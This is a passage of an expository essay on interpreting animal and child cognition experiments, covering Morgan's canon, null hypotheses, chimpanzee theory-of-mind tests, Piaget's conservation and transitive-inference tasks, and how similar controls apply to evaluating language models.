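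Unlike the appeal to simplicity, this argument is based on how minds come about. But it supports the weak canon better than the strong one. The understanding might have evolved because it helped with something else, in which case the dog would have it even though opening the gate was no evidence of it. A higher faculty might also do a task better than the lower faculty that already did it. Karin-D'Arcy herself gives the example of a mother whose child whines while reaching for a toy. If the mother understands that the child wants the toy, she can stop the whining sooner next time and can also use the toy as a reward.

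### Why a failed test does not show that an ability is missing

A failed test may give little reason to believe that an animal lacks a higher ability. Statistical practice can still make the strong canon look like ordinary scientific method, because "this animal has no higher ability" seems a natural null hypothesis.

Suppose a chimpanzee has 20 chances to find food under one of two cups. A chimpanzee that guesses will get 15 or more right only about 2 per cent of the time, so the researcher makes 15 the pass mark. A chimpanzee that has the ability being tested, but is easily distracted and chooses correctly only 70 per cent of the time, will fail 58 per cent of such tests. A guesser will fail 98 per cent of them. Failure is therefore weak evidence that the ability is missing, because a guesser is only about 1.7 times as likely to fail as a capable but distracted animal.

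A longer test would give stronger evidence. With 100 trials and a pass mark of 59, the distracted chimpanzee would fail less than 1 per cent of the time. But extra trials reduce the effect of bad luck, not of task demands. If the animal can't see the cups properly or doesn't want the food, it will keep failing however long the test lasts.

Passing the test makes guessing unlikely, but an animal that learns by association may also get 15 right. William Bausman and Marta Halina, in *Not null enough* (2018), call "it is only association" a pseudo-null hypothesis. Researchers treat it like a statistical null because it seems simple, but it is a substantial claim about what is going on in the animal and needs evidence like any other. Irina Mikhalevich, in *Experiment and animal minds* (2015), argues that choosing the simplest hypothesis as the null leads researchers to miss abilities that animals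 have. She proposes choosing the hypothesis with the best evidence so far.

The choice of null hypothesis can also favour the higher explanation. Karin-D'Arcy criticises some researchers for starting from the assumption that apes and humans are alike. Experiments on a few apes, seldom repeated, are unlikely to overturn that assumption, so apes get credit for human-like minds by default. She would start instead from what is true of the wider group, such as primates or mammals in general. A failure to find a difference would then suggest that humans were acting like apes rather than the reverse. Her proposal is more consistent with the canon, but small experiments are just as unlikely to overturn her default.

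Many failed tests are never published. For *The hidden side of animal cognition research*, Farrar, Ostojić and Clayton (2021) surveyed 210 researchers. Of the 144 who explained why some of their studies had gone unpublished, 29 mentioned negative or uninteresting results and 31 mentioned inconclusive ones. One respondent pointed out that researchers usually design their controls to check that a success is genuine, so a failure needs extra controls before anyone can interpret it. If failures are more likely to go unpublished, the published record will make animals look more capable than they are. This works against the underattribution that the strong canon encourages, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

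### What comparative psychologists think of the canon

Farrar and colleagues also asked whether Morgan's canon is important to use when interpreting results. Of the 210 researchers, 38.6 per cent agreed somewhat and 31.9 per cent agreed strongly. They quoted Morgan's 1903 wording but left out his qualification about independent evidence, and they didn't distinguish the strong reading from the weak one, so a researcher could agree and mean only that it is wise to check for lower explanations.

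The written comments were more mixed. Thirty researchers said that parsimony matters, while 16 criticised the canon or qualified their support for it. One wrote that the canon often creates bias instead of reducing it, and that an animal's place on the evolutionary tree is often a better guide. Another said that psychologists would need to know which processes are lower before they could use the canon well.

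In 2025 Voudouris, Farrar, Cheke and Halina published a survey of over 200 comparative psychologists on the canon and the distinction between associative and cognitive processes. According to Halina, the scientists don't appear to see the canon as drawing a line between association and cognition, although its critics often describe it as a rule for preferring association. She also cites the survey for her claim that most people now read the canon as a principle of parsimony, a reading Morgan rejected. But people who prefer the simplest explanation may measure simplicity differently, by counting cognitive processes, evolutionary changes or something else.

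*Morgan's ghosts* (2025), a commentary in the same journal issue, concludes from the survey that researchers still value the canon but apply it more flexibly and less dogmatically than in the past. The claim that they still value it fits the earlier survey. The comparison with the past is harder to support, since the commentary also describes the new survey as the first empirical look at what the canon means to the scientists who use it.

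If working scientists are this flexible, the objections to the strong canon apply to fewer of them than its textbook wording suggests. Fitzpatrick had already suggested that many who state the canon in its strong form don't follow it in their research. But scientists may be less flexible when judging other people's work. Mercado predicted in 2016 that peer reviewers would go on attacking papers that break the rule, and a survey of opinions cannot show whether they do.

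## Anthropodenial and the tests of what chimpanzees know about others

Under Morgan's canon, anyone who credits an animal with a higher faculty needs evidence. In *Are we in anthropodenial?* (1997), the primatologist Frans de Waal argued that when the animal is an ape, anyone who denies the faculty needs evidence too. He coined "anthropodenial" for blindness to what humans and other animals have in common. The opposite error is anthropomorphism, attributing human characteristics to something non-human without sufficient evidence.

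One of de Waal's examples was Binti Jua, a gorilla at Brookfield Zoo near Chicago. In 1996 a three-year-old boy fell 20 feet into her enclosure, and she picked him up, patted his back and carried him to a door. Some scientists suggested that her maternal instinct was confused, because people had raised her and used a stuffed toy to teach her parental skills. De Waal replied that she had her own baby on her back and would hardly mistake a boy in a red T-shirt for a gorilla. He also complained of a double standard. When someone rescues a dog hit by a car, he argued, nobody explains the kindness away by asking whether the rescuer grew up near a kennel.

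De Waal's underlying argument is that because humans and apes are close relatives, similar behaviour in the two probably comes from similar mental processes. Anyone who disagrees has to assume that a large mental gap opened in a short evolutionary time while the behaviour stayed the same. That assumption needs as much support as the assumption that a gorilla can feel sympathy.

Even if this is right, it doesn't show what the shared causes are. In *Evolution and the Problem of Other Minds*, Sober distinguishes between inferring others' mental states from their behaviour alone and inferring them from what you notice in your own mind when you behave the same way. De Waal's argument uses the second kind of inference, so it depends on our knowing why people act as they do. If people often act out of habit and only think they reasoned, the apes may be acting out of habit too.

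The psychologist Daniel Povinelli doubts that similar behaviour is good evidence of similar minds, even within one species. In *The Minds of Humans and Apes Are Different Outcomes of an Evolutionary Experiment* (2001), he describes a test in which one person looks into a closed box and another only touches it. Four-year-olds realise that the person who looked knows what is inside, but three-year-olds seem not to. Yet children of both ages behave much the same with their families and friends.

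De Waal's argument is strongest for apes, whose senses are much like ours, and weaker for more distant species such as his own example of the star-nosed mole, which feels its way around with 22 tentacles on its nose. It gives no support to claims about language models, which have no ancestor in common with people. Even for apes, it only makes a shared cause more likely. An opinion piece in The Scientist, *Assessing Frans de Waal’s Assessment of Animal Intelligence*, objects that de Waal treats mental continuity between species as a fact to illustrate rather than a hypothesis to test. But in 1997, at least, he wanted people to use the resemblance between animals and people to think of hypotheses and then test them.

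### Macphail's null hypothesis

The psychologist Euan Macphail had already proposed a more sweeping default in *Vertebrate Intelligence* (1985). He argued that the evidence had not shown any difference in intelligence, of kind or degree, among non-human vertebrates, so researchers should assume that a goldfish, a pigeon and a chimpanzee are equally intelligent until someone shows otherwise. He made an exception for humans, whose intelligence he thought might differ only because of an inborn capacity for language.

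Macphail's reason was that species differ in many other ways that affect test scores, such as eyesight, hands and interest in the reward. He called these contextual variables, and most of them are task demands in the sense used here. Nobody can make a goldfish and a rat equally hungry, because there is no common scale for their hunger. Researchers can instead test the fish at many levels of hunger. If it fails at all of them, hunger is probably not the reason. This takes a long time, and Macphail found that few people had done it.

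Some striking cases supported Macphail's view. In 1981 researchers reported that pigeons did worse than rats in a radial maze, which has several arms leading out from its centre, and suggested that pigeons had a poor memory for places they had visited. Macphail suspected that the test was at fault. In *The comparative psychology of intelligence* (1987), he reported that two other researchers had since made small changes to the maze and the training, and that their pigeons had done as well as the rats in the earlier study.

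The journal published replies from other psychologists alongside that article. Edmund Fantino wrote that the null hypothesis was "almost inviolate in principle", because he could not see what data could reject it. Patricia Goldman-Rakic and Todd Preuss complained that when one species does worse, researchers keep changing the test until that species does well. They said the burden of proof had long fallen more heavily on those who claimed a difference.

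Thomas, in *Overcoming contextual variables, negative results, and Macphail's null hypothesis*, added that it was unfair to demand repeated failures when journals seldom publish them. In an unpublished experiment of his own, he gave rats 300 problems in which they had to pick the odd one out of three objects, with five attempts at each. The rats soon did better than chance on their second attempts, so they could evidently see or smell the objects and wanted the food. But they never beat chance on their first attempts, when only the idea of oddness could help them.

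Macphail's answer shows how hard it was to refute him. He suggested that the rats might be able to learn about oddness but had found it easier to learn which particular object brought food. He also named an experiment that could count against him, in which rats would get only one attempt at each problem and so could use only oddness to choose. If they still failed, the case that they cannot learn it would be much stronger.

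Macphail told Fantino that the hypothesis could be refuted, because humans had refuted it for their own species. No change in the test, he said, would teach a dolphin differential calculus. That is hard to dispute, but it is a judgement of plausibility. Macphail accepted that humans were different without the long series of varied tests he required before accepting that rats and pigeons differed.

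In *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence*, Colombo, Scarf and Zentall (2021) summed up a collection of papers that revisited Macphail's hypothesis after three decades. Almost all the papers agreed with him that intelligence does not differ in kind between species, but most rejected his claim that it does not differ in degree, for example in how fast or how flexibly a species learns. The contributors were not a random sample of the field, and two of the editors had defended much the same view in *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?* (2020). But the hypothesis has clearly lost some support, which suggests that Fantino was too pessimistic.

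Macphail and de Waal both started by assuming that species are similar, but they reached very different conclusions about apes. Macphail thought that learning by association might explain most of what animals do, in which case chimpanzees would be no more intelligent than goldfish. De Waal saw chimpanzees as more like humans. To choose between these views, researchers needed a test that chimpanzees could not pass by association alone.

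### Begging from people who could not see

Much of the work has been on theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states such as seeing, wanting and believing to others and to use those states to predict their behavior. David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term in 1978, when they asked whether chimpanzees have this ability.

Povinelli and Timothy Eddy published the best-known negative answer in 1996. They worked with seven young chimpanzees that had grown up together in a nursery with human caretakers. Each chimpanzee entered a room with a clear plastic panel and learned to beg for food by reaching through the hole in front of a person. When only one person was there, the chimpanzees chose the right hole 98 per cent of the time. On two trials in every ten there were two people, only one of whom could see the chimpanzee.

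| The two people | Whom the chimpanzees begged from |
|---|---|
| One facing them, one with her back turned | The one facing them |
| One with a bucket over her head, one without | Either |
| One with her hands over her eyes, one without | Either |
| One blindfolded over the eyes, one over the mouth | Either |
| Both with their backs turned, one looking over her shoulder | Either |
| One with a screen in front of her face, one without | Either at first; after several more experiments, the one without |

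The chimpanzees might have succeeded with the turned back because it was the easiest case, or because they had learned the task with people who faced them and were only looking for the front of a body. Povinelli separated the two explanations by having both people turn their backs while one looked over her shoulder. A chimpanzee that understood seeing should have chosen her, but the chimpanzees guessed, as they would if they were only looking for the front of a body.

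When the chimpanzees finally learned to avoid the person behind the screen, they also began to choose the person looking over her shoulder. They might have come to understand that the task was about seeing, or they might have learned to look for a face. The blindfold test could distinguish these explanations because both people showed an equal amount of face, and the chimpanzees still chose between them at random.

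Povinelli usually gave each animal only four test trials per experiment, to keep it from learning the answer, so the whole group had only 28. If the chimpanzees had understood seeing but chosen correctly only 70 per cent of the time, an experiment of that size would have missed the usual standard of significance nearly half the time. One failure is therefore weak evidence that they did not understand seeing, but several failures in the pattern that Povinelli's simpler explanation predicted are considerably stronger evidence.

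Another of his experiments suggested the opposite. A person glanced at the far side of a partition that hid part of the room from the chimpanzee. If chimpanzees simply turn to look along the line of someone's gaze, they should have looked at the wall behind them. Instead they leaned round to see the other side of the partition, as if they knew that the person could not see through it. Povinelli wrote that this result troubled him. Call (2001) thought low-level explanations could not account for such findings. He noted that chimpanzees who followed a person's gaze and found only the ceiling looked back at the person, apparently to check where the person was looking.

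### Competing for food that a rival had or had not seen

Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello thought the begging task was unnatural. Chimpanzees seldom help one another get food that one of them could keep for itself, so they may not expect a person to help them get it. This was a good way to attribute their failure to the test, because it identified a specific demand (understanding that the person wanted to cooperate) and predicted that chimpanzees would do better in competition.

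In 2000 Hare and colleagues put a low-ranking and a high-ranking chimpanzee in cages on either side of a third cage that held two pieces of food. The dominant took whatever food she could see. When a barrier hid one piece from the dominant, the subordinate went for that piece much more often than for the one they could both see. The subordinate had a short head start, so she could not wait to see what the dominant did.

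Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli suggested that subordinates may feel safer eating beside a barrier. But this would not explain the results of the next study, *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?* (2001), in which the food was always behind a barrier, on the subordinate's side. The conditions differed only in what the dominant had seen beforehand. Either she watched the experimenter hide the food, or her door was shut while it was hidden, or she watched and the experimenter then moved the food while her door was shut. The subordinate saw everything. When the subordinate chose, the dominant's door was closed and the scene looked the same in every condition.

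Nine subordinates took part, in 33 pairs and 528 trials. Eight of them got more food when the dominant had not watched it being hidden than when she had, and the ninth got the same amount either way. The result was the same, eight out of eight, when the experimenter had secretly moved the food. Their scores did not change over the four sessions, so they probably did not learn this behavior during the experiment. On some trials when the dominant knew where the food was, the subordinate sat in her own cage for the full 30 seconds and stared at the closed door opposite.

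In both versions of the test in which the food was moved, the subordinates saw the dominant watching, yet they did better when she had missed the move. Fear at the sight of her watching would not explain that difference, though it could explain why they held back after she had seen the food hidden. In a second experiment, Hare and colleagues let one dominant watch and then, in half the trials, replaced her with another who had not. Seven of the eight subordinates got more food when competing against the newcomer, and the eighth did equally well against both.

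In a third experiment, they hid two pieces of food and predicted that subordinates would go for the one the dominant didn't know about, but found no reliable preference. They attributed this to the changed nature of the competition, which is plausible because there was food behind both barriers and a subordinate could never choose an empty one. But they gave this explanation after the prediction had failed, so it needed its own test, just as a sceptic's explanation would.

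### The behaviour-reading objection

Derek Penn and Povinelli replied in 2007 that none of this was evidence of a theory of mind. They pointed out that a chimpanzee cannot observe what another chimpanzee sees and has to work it out from something visible, such as an open door or the direction of a face. A subordinate could therefore follow the rule "avoid food if this particular dominant was facing it when the food was put in its present place." This rule gives the right answer in all the successful experiments, including the one with the swapped rival, and it does not refer to seeing or knowing.

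A chimpanzee with a theory of mind would need the same information about doors and faces as one without. It would only add a step, from "she was facing the food" to "she saw it" and then to "she will go for it". If the animal can learn directly that someone facing the food will go for it, the extra step changes nothing that an experimenter can observe, so repeating the experiment with more chimpanzees would not show whether they take that step.

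Behaviour-reading would require the chimpanzee to group many different postures and sight lines together, remember who had been where and apply what it knew to new situations. Penn and Povinelli accept that this takes sophisticated thought. The weakness of their explanation is that someone can make up a rule after nearly any result, as Buckner (2013) points out in *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum*, citing Logan Fletcher and Peter Carruthers. Macphail's appeal to contextual variables had the same problem. A behaviour-reading rule is a serious rival explanation only when someone writes it down before the experiment.

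### Eye movements and false beliefs

In a false-belief test, researchers check whether the subject expects someone to act on a belief that the subject knows to be false. Chimpanzees had done badly at this even in competitive tasks. Kaminski, Call and Tomasello (2008) found that chimpanzees took account of whether a rival knew where food was, but not of whether she was mistaken about it, while six-year-old children took account of both.

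Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues tried a test with fewer demands in 2016. They tracked the eyes of chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans as they watched films, so the apes did not have to choose anything or compete with anyone. In one film, a man watched someone in an ape costume hide in one of two haystacks. While the man was away, the costumed figure ran off. He came back with a stick, and the researchers recorded which haystack the apes looked at before he struck. The figure was no longer in either, so an ape that looked at the haystack where the man had last seen the figure was not just looking at where the figure was.

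Of the 30 apes that looked at either haystack, 20 looked first at the one where the man would wrongly expect to find the figure. A split that uneven would occur by chance about one time in ten. In a second film, about a stolen object and two boxes, 17 of 22 looked first at the correct box, a split that would occur by chance less than 2 per cent of the time. The second result is fairly strong and the first is weak, and we can learn little about any individual ape from either.

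Cecilia Heyes offered a simpler explanation. The colours, shapes and movements in the films might have drawn the apes' attention or jogged their memory in a way that happened to send their eyes to the right place. She called this submentalising and proposed testing for it by showing the same events with objects in place of the man. Krupenye and colleagues ran that test in 2017. The apes followed the film but made far fewer anticipatory looks, and they showed no significant preference for the right place. This counts against Heyes's explanation, though not decisively. The apes may have cared less about what a moving shape would do next, and with so few looks the researchers could easily have missed a small preference.

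Heyes's explanation also differs from behaviour-reading. An ape might expect the man to go to where the figure was when he last faced it, which would produce the same eye movements even if the ape had no concept of belief. Replacing the man with a shape does not rule out behaviour-reading.

### Goggles and barriers

In 1998 Heyes proposed a way round the behaviour-reading problem, which Povinelli later took up. A chimpanzee tries on two pairs of goggles that look different from the outside. It can see through one pair but not the other. It then begs from two people, each wearing one of the pairs. Because the chimpanzee has never seen how other people behave in the goggles, it can only draw on its own experience of wearing them when choosing whom to beg from.

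Povinelli's laboratory tried this with buckets that had clear or opaque visors, and the chimpanzees failed. But this was again the begging task, in which the humans are helpful. In 2015 other researchers used objects that a chimpanzee could see through only from close up. The chimpanzees used their own experience of the objects when they had to compete with a person for food, but not when they only had to follow the person's gaze.

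In *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action in a false-belief test* (2019), Kano and colleagues combined this idea with the eye-tracking test. Some apes first played with a barrier that they could see through from close up, and others with one that looked the same but was opaque. All of them then watched a film of a man going behind the barrier while someone moved an object he wanted. Only the apes that had played with the opaque barrier looked at the place where the man would wrongly search before he did so. Senju and colleagues had tested 18-month-old infants in a similar way, with real and trick blindfolds.

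This is the best evidence so far that apes have some grasp of what others see. Both groups watched the same film, so its colours and movements cannot explain why they looked in different places. The apes had not seen people behave around the barrier, so they cannot have been following a rule learned from watching them. A sceptic can still suggest that the apes learned "I can't keep track of things from behind that" and expected the same of the man. But extending a rule about what one can find out from oneself to another comes close to what most people mean by understanding that he can't see.

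### Unequal tests for apes and children

Many of these experiments compare apes with children, but in a 2007 review, Christophe Boesch found that hardly any gave both the same chance. As Buckner reports, the apes were usually captives, separated from their mothers and tested by humans, often with unfamiliar materials. The children lived at home, had a parent nearby and were tested by their own species with familiar materials.

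In *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* (2019), David Leavens, Kim Bard and William Hopkins similarly criticised studies that compare Western children with apes that have little experience of Western social habits, and that use different procedures for the two groups. They argued that a difference in scores cannot show that species is the cause, because upbringing, practice and the test itself also differ.

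Povinelli tried to make the comparison between chimpanzees and children fairer. His chimpanzees saw people every day, and he set up a centre where children could do similar tasks. But growing up in a nursery of young chimpanzees is still very different from growing up in a family. Sarah Boysen and two colleagues reported in 2008 that their chimpanzees passed some of the tasks that Povinelli and Eddy's had failed, and suggested that this was because they had worked with people for longer. If so, Povinelli and Eddy's chimpanzees failed partly because of their upbringing. The longer experience may also have given Boysen's chimpanzees more time to learn rules about faces and eyes.

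A species-fair comparison allows for the different constraints on each species, so an ape's failure should count for less when the children had help that the ape did not. The tests need not be identical, since the same task can suit one species and not the other.

### Anthropofabulation

Buckner thinks fairer experiments alone would not end the dispute, because part of it is about what "theory of mind" means. Both sides agree that chimpanzees respond well to what others can see when they compete and mostly badly when they are supposed to cooperate. Tomasello and Call have used a broad sense of the term in which success in competition is enough. Penn and Povinelli say that theory of mind is essentially the ability to reason about mental states across very different situations, and by that definition the same results show that chimpanzees do not have it.

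Buckner objects to the standard the sceptics set. Penn and Povinelli say that an animal represents another's mental state if something in its own mind varies with that state "in a generally reliable manner", but they do not say how reliably, or in how many situations. Perfect reliability cannot be necessary, since people often misread each other. Low reliability can even be sensible. Missing real anger could get a chimpanzee killed, so it makes sense for it to flee at the slightest hint of anger, even if it often flees for nothing.

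According to Buckner, the sceptics fill this gap with the best that humans can do. He calls judging non-humans this way anthropofabulation. It combines two mistakes, defining an ability by its human level and overestimating that level. People often act on habit or on cues from the situation and afterwards make up a reasoned explanation. If most human social behaviour relies on the same cues that chimpanzees use, a definition that excludes chimpanzees will also exclude most of that behaviour.

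His remedy, taken from David Hume, is to set the standard by what children and ordinary adults typically do, and to be as sceptical of the humans as of the animals. Sceptics can still study exceptional human abilities, but should give those abilities another name. He has since made the same argument about how people judge neural networks.

Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk had already denied the charge in 2004. They said they had always thought of theory of mind as a matter of degree, with different species able to represent different mental states. Buckner accepts that they would count an animal's ability to understand seeing as theory of mind, even if it didn't understand belief or desire. But he objects that they still require this ability to work as reliably and as widely as it does in humans at their best.

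The charge fits Penn and Povinelli's definition quite well. Povinelli has conceded that people do not rely on this kind of reasoning in most everyday dealings with others, and has written that adults approach social situations "in more chimp-like ways than young children". He is therefore not overrating humans unknowingly, but if he knows that people seldom use the ability, he needs a better reason for saying that nothing less deserves the name.

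This criticism is much less fair to the begging experiments. Choosing between a person who can see and one with a bucket on her head is not an exceptional human achievement. Povinelli notes that even three-year-olds know you cannot see a picture with your hands over your eyes. He wrote down what each explanation predicted, gave the chimpanzees several more chances when he doubted his results, and published the partition experiment, which went against his view. The problem with the begging experiments was the task demand that Hare and colleagues identified, which has nothing to do with the meaning of "theory of mind".

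Changing the vocabulary also doesn't remove the behaviour-reading objection. An ape might predict what a man will do from the direction of his face or from an idea of what he has seen, and which it uses is a question about the ape's mind, whatever anyone calls it. Buckner agrees that the dispute is not merely verbal. The goggles test shows this best, because Povinelli, a leading sceptic who helped to set the standard, accepted it as a test that chimpanzees could pass, and infants of 18 months have passed a version of it. Apes passed another version in 2019.

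## Piaget's conservation and hidden-object tasks

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget (1896–1980) studied how children's reasoning changes as they grow up. Using simple materials such as counters, sticks and a toy under a cloth, he found that young children made mistakes that surprise adults, and he concluded that they lacked the abilities he was testing. Other psychologists later redesigned his tests, and much younger children passed. Sceptics then asked, as they had about Clever Hans and the chimpanzees, whether the children passed because they had the ability being tested or for some other reason.

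Few researchers dispute Piaget's observations, and Gelman and Baillargeon (1983) note in *A Review of Some Piagetian Concepts* that many have replicated them. The disagreement is about how to interpret the children's failures.

### Two rows of counters

Gelman (1978), in *Cognitive Development*, describes the usual test of number conservation. The experimenter lays out a row of 10 red checkers and a row of 10 blue ones, each red checker opposite a blue one, and asks whether the rows have the same number. Nearly every child says yes. The experimenter then spreads out one row and asks again. Children of seven or eight say the number is still the same, but five-year-olds usually say the longer row has more.

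Piaget used the term conservation for the older children's understanding that the number of objects stays the same when only their arrangement changes. He thought that younger children judged by appearances and could not yet mentally reverse what the experimenter had done. He estimated that children conserve number from about the age of six or seven, the amount of clay in a ball from about eight, and its weight from about ten.

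In this procedure, an adult asks a question, gets the right answer, deliberately rearranges the counters and then asks the same question again. In ordinary conversation, repeating the question like this would suggest that the first answer was wrong or that the rearrangement mattered. A child who knows that the number is the same might decide that the adult is now asking about length.

Susan Rose and Marion Blank tested this in 1974 by leaving out the first question. ShortCutsTV (2011), which makes teaching materials, reports that six-year-olds were more likely to answer correctly when they heard the question only once. Judith Samuel and Peter Bryant repeated the comparison in 1984 with 252 children aged five to eight, using counters, clay and liquid. They added a group who saw only the final arrangement. The children answered 12 questions each, and made these average numbers of errors:

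| | Question asked twice | Question asked once | Saw only the final arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Five-year-olds** | 8.5 | 7.3 | 8.6 |
| **Eight-year-olds** | 1.7 | 1.3 | 3.3 |

The third group could judge only by how things looked after the change. Children who heard the question once did better than this group, so they must have used what they had seen before the change. But leaving out the first question reduced the five-year-olds' errors by only 1.2, while the eight-year-olds made 6.8 fewer errors than the five-year-olds on the standard test. The repeated question was a real task demand, but it explains only a small part of the younger children's difficulty.

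### The naughty teddy

James McGarrigle and Margaret Donaldson got a much larger effect in *Conservation Accidents* (1974). They thought the experimenter's deliberate action misled children by drawing their attention to length just before the second question. So they introduced a "naughty teddy" who liked to spoil games. The teddy escaped from his box and pushed the counters out of line, apparently by accident, and the experimenter then asked the second question as usual.

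They tested 80 children aged between four years two months and six years three months on number and length, both with the teddy and in the standard way. Fifty (63 per cent) conserved when the teddy made the change, compared with 13 (16 per cent) when the experimenter did. The video journal JoVE describes a recent repetition with 20 children aged four to six, in which the teddy group gave 62 per cent correct answers and the standard group 12 per cent. Each row in that study had only four counters, so some children could have found the answer by counting, but both groups saw the same counters, so this can't explain the difference.

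McGarrigle and Donaldson took their result to mean that the standard test underestimates children. Another explanation is that a child excited by a teddy bear leaping out of a box may not notice what happens to the counters. When the experimenter asks again, the child may simply repeat the earlier answer, "the same", which is correct on this test.

Chris Moore and Douglas Frye separated the two explanations in 1986 by having the teddy sometimes change the number of counters. "The same" was then the wrong answer, and the two explanations made different predictions:

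| | Teddy only moves the counters | Teddy adds or removes a counter |
|---|---|---|
| **Child who keeps track of number** | "The same" | "Different" |
| **Child who is distracted and repeats the first answer** | "The same" | "The same" |

Moore and Frye found that children tended to say "the same" even when the teddy had changed the number, so at least some of the children's success with the teddy came from distraction.

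Any redesign that raises scores needs a check like this one. Taking away a task demand may let children show what they know, or it may make the right answer easier to reach without knowing anything. Both raise the score on the original questions. To tell them apart, the tester has to keep the new format and change the facts, so that a child with the ability will change the answer and a child without it will not. A useful measure is

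discrimination = share who say "the same" when the number is unchanged − share who say "the same" when it has changed

Suppose that in the standard test 16 per cent of children say "the same" when the number is unchanged and 6 per cent say it when the number has changed. Discrimination, the difference between the two figures, is 10 percentage points. If using the teddy raises the figures to 63 and 53 per cent, discrimination is still 10 points, and the children are just more likely to say "the same" whether or not the number has changed. If the first figure rises to 63 per cent but the second stays at 6, discrimination rises to 57 points, and using the teddy has revealed an ability.

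Moore and Frye's result does not restore Piaget's original conclusion, because children also did better in redesigned tasks that had no teddy to distract them. Gelman and Baillargeon describe an experiment in which Ellen Markman (1979) gave four- and five-year-olds the standard test but used the word "soldiers" with some children and "army" with others. Those who heard "soldiers" did poorly, as usual, while those who heard "army" got an average of 3.2 out of 4 right. The "army" group often explained that nothing had been added or taken away, which a distracted child would have no particular reason to say.

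In another experiment, Gold (1978) had 29 children of about five and a half count the objects in pairs of rows and say whether the numbers were the same. After eight such trials, at least 20 of them passed each of two standard number tests, while none of the 19 children in a comparison group did. Some of the practice rows had different numbers, so the children could not have simply learned to say "the same". Six weeks later, 19 of the trained children also conserved liquid, which they could not count. Eight trials seem too few to teach a child a new concept. Gold thought the trials had mostly changed how the children understood the question, and Gelman and Baillargeon agree.

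In *BabyReasoningBench*, Dhole (2026) gave written versions of the teddy test to two small language models, trained on about 10 million and 100 million words of the kind of language children hear. On 11 multiple-choice questions about accidental conservation, the model trained on less text got all 11 right and the other got 6. It is unlikely that the first model understood number and that training on more text removed this understanding. A preference for words such as "the same" could produce a perfect score, and Dhole gives no separate score for questions in which the accident changes the number. Dhole notes that most of these tasks are trivial for the leading models, but researchers would need to check those models for the same preference before crediting them with conservation.

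### Remembering which stick is longer

Transitive inference means combining known relations to reach a new one, such as concluding that stick A is longer than stick C because A is longer than B and B is longer than C. In Piaget's version of the task, the child compares A with B and then B with C, and must say whether A or C is longer without seeing them side by side. Piaget found that children usually failed before about age seven. He thought they could not yet treat B as both shorter than one stick and longer than another.

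Bryant and Trabasso suspected in 1971 that the children were forgetting the facts they had to reason from. A child who no longer remembers that B was longer than C cannot work out the answer, however good the child's logic, so Bryant and Trabasso made sure that the children remembered these facts.

Bryant and Trabasso used five sticks of different colours, A to E, in order of length. A box hid the bottoms of the sticks and the tops all stuck out by the same amount, so the children had to learn which colour was longer. The children learned the four neighbouring pairs (A and B, B and C, C and D, D and E), first one pair at a time and then in random order. Bryant and Trabasso then tested them on all ten pairs, without telling them whether they were right.

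There was a good reason to use five sticks. With only three, A is the longer stick whenever the child sees it, and C is always the shorter one. A child can get the final question right by remembering that A is "the long one". The same trick works for most of the new pairs with five sticks:

| New pair | Is one of the sticks always longer, or always shorter, in training? |
|---|---|
| A and C, A and D | Yes, A is always longer |
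| A and E | Yes, both |
| B and E, C and E | Yes, E is always shorter |
| **B and D** | **No** |

During training, B and D were each the longer stick as often as the shorter one, and the children never saw them together, so remembering sticks as "long" or "short" would not help with this pair. Children as young as four still chose correctly at least 78 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. Gelman and Baillargeon report that success on B and D was closely related to how well a child remembered the pairs linking them, as expected if memory had been the obstacle.

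Some psychologists objected that so much training might have taught the children to reason in this way. The training never compared B with D, so it could not have taught them that answer directly. It is harder to rule out that they learned a general strategy of putting the sticks in order. Trabasso later found that children seemed to do this, building a mental picture of the whole row and reading the answer off it instead of reasoning from one pair to the next. Adults do the same, so this is a poor reason to say that only the children lack the ability.

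### Monkeys, pigeons and crows

In 1973 Bénédicte de Boysson-Bardies and Kevin O'Regan proposed how a child could choose B over D without any inference. The child learns that A is long and E is short. The sticks in the middle are sometimes the longer of a pair and sometimes the shorter, so they get no label. But because B was sometimes paired with A, the child comes to associate B with "long", and because D was sometimes paired with E, the child comes to associate D with "short". When B and D appear together, the child picks B.

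Gelman and Baillargeon thought that this explanation would require children to go out of their way to make the task difficult, and they cite a 1975 study that found no evidence for it. The explanation does seem far-fetched if it describes a deliberate strategy, but associations can form without one. A very similar idea became important when animals began to pass such tasks.

In 1977 Brendan McGonigle and Margaret Chalmers reported that squirrel monkeys could pass a version of the transitive inference test. Pigeons and rats later passed too. Animals can't answer questions about length, so the experimenters rewarded them for choosing A over B, B over C and so on, and then offered them B and D. Most chose B. Either transitive inference is much more widespread than Piaget thought, or animals can pass the test in an easier way that doesn't require it.

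There are at least two possible explanations. In 1991 Lorenzo von Fersen and colleagues suggested that some of the value of A, which always brings food, transfers to B because the pigeon sees them together. D gets no such benefit from E, which never brings food. This is another form of the children's "long" and "short" associations.

The other possibility is that B has a better record of rewards than D. A pigeon soon learns to pick A over B, so it seldom picks B in that pair. It finds C and D harder to tell apart, because each brings food in one pair and not in another, so it picks D without reward more often than B. By the end of training, the pigeon has been rewarded for a larger share of its B choices than its D choices. The design prevented children from using labels, but it left pigeons able to use their record of rewards.

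Olga Lazareva and colleagues tested these explanations in 2004 with eight hooded crows. The crows chose between coloured cards, each with a circle on the back. The circles became smaller from card A to card E for four of the birds and were all the same size for the other four. The researchers also arranged the training so that D had a better record of rewards than B.

A crow that relied on rewards should have chosen D. The crows that had seen the circles shrink strongly preferred B, while the others chose more or less at random. Both groups had seen B with A and D with E, so value transferring from one card to another could not explain the difference either. The groups were very small, with four birds each, but the experiment set the suspected cue against the right answer, as Pfungst had done with Hans by staying bent over past the right number.

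### Transitive inference in language models

Sunayana Rane and colleagues (2024) used transitive inference as a case study in applying the principles of animal research to language models. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recommends their paper in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, where she argues that AI researchers too rarely design experiments to rule out other ways of getting the right answer.

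A language model could pass this test without making the inference. A model that says an elephant is bigger than a mouse may have read it somewhere, so the tester needs invented names or objects. If the prompt lists the pairs in order, B comes before D, and the model could pick whichever it read first. The tester can prevent this by shuffling the pairs. The equivalent of Lazareva's control would be to state several times that D is longer than E, so that D appears as the longer stick more often than B. A model that picks the stick most often described as longer would then choose D instead of B.

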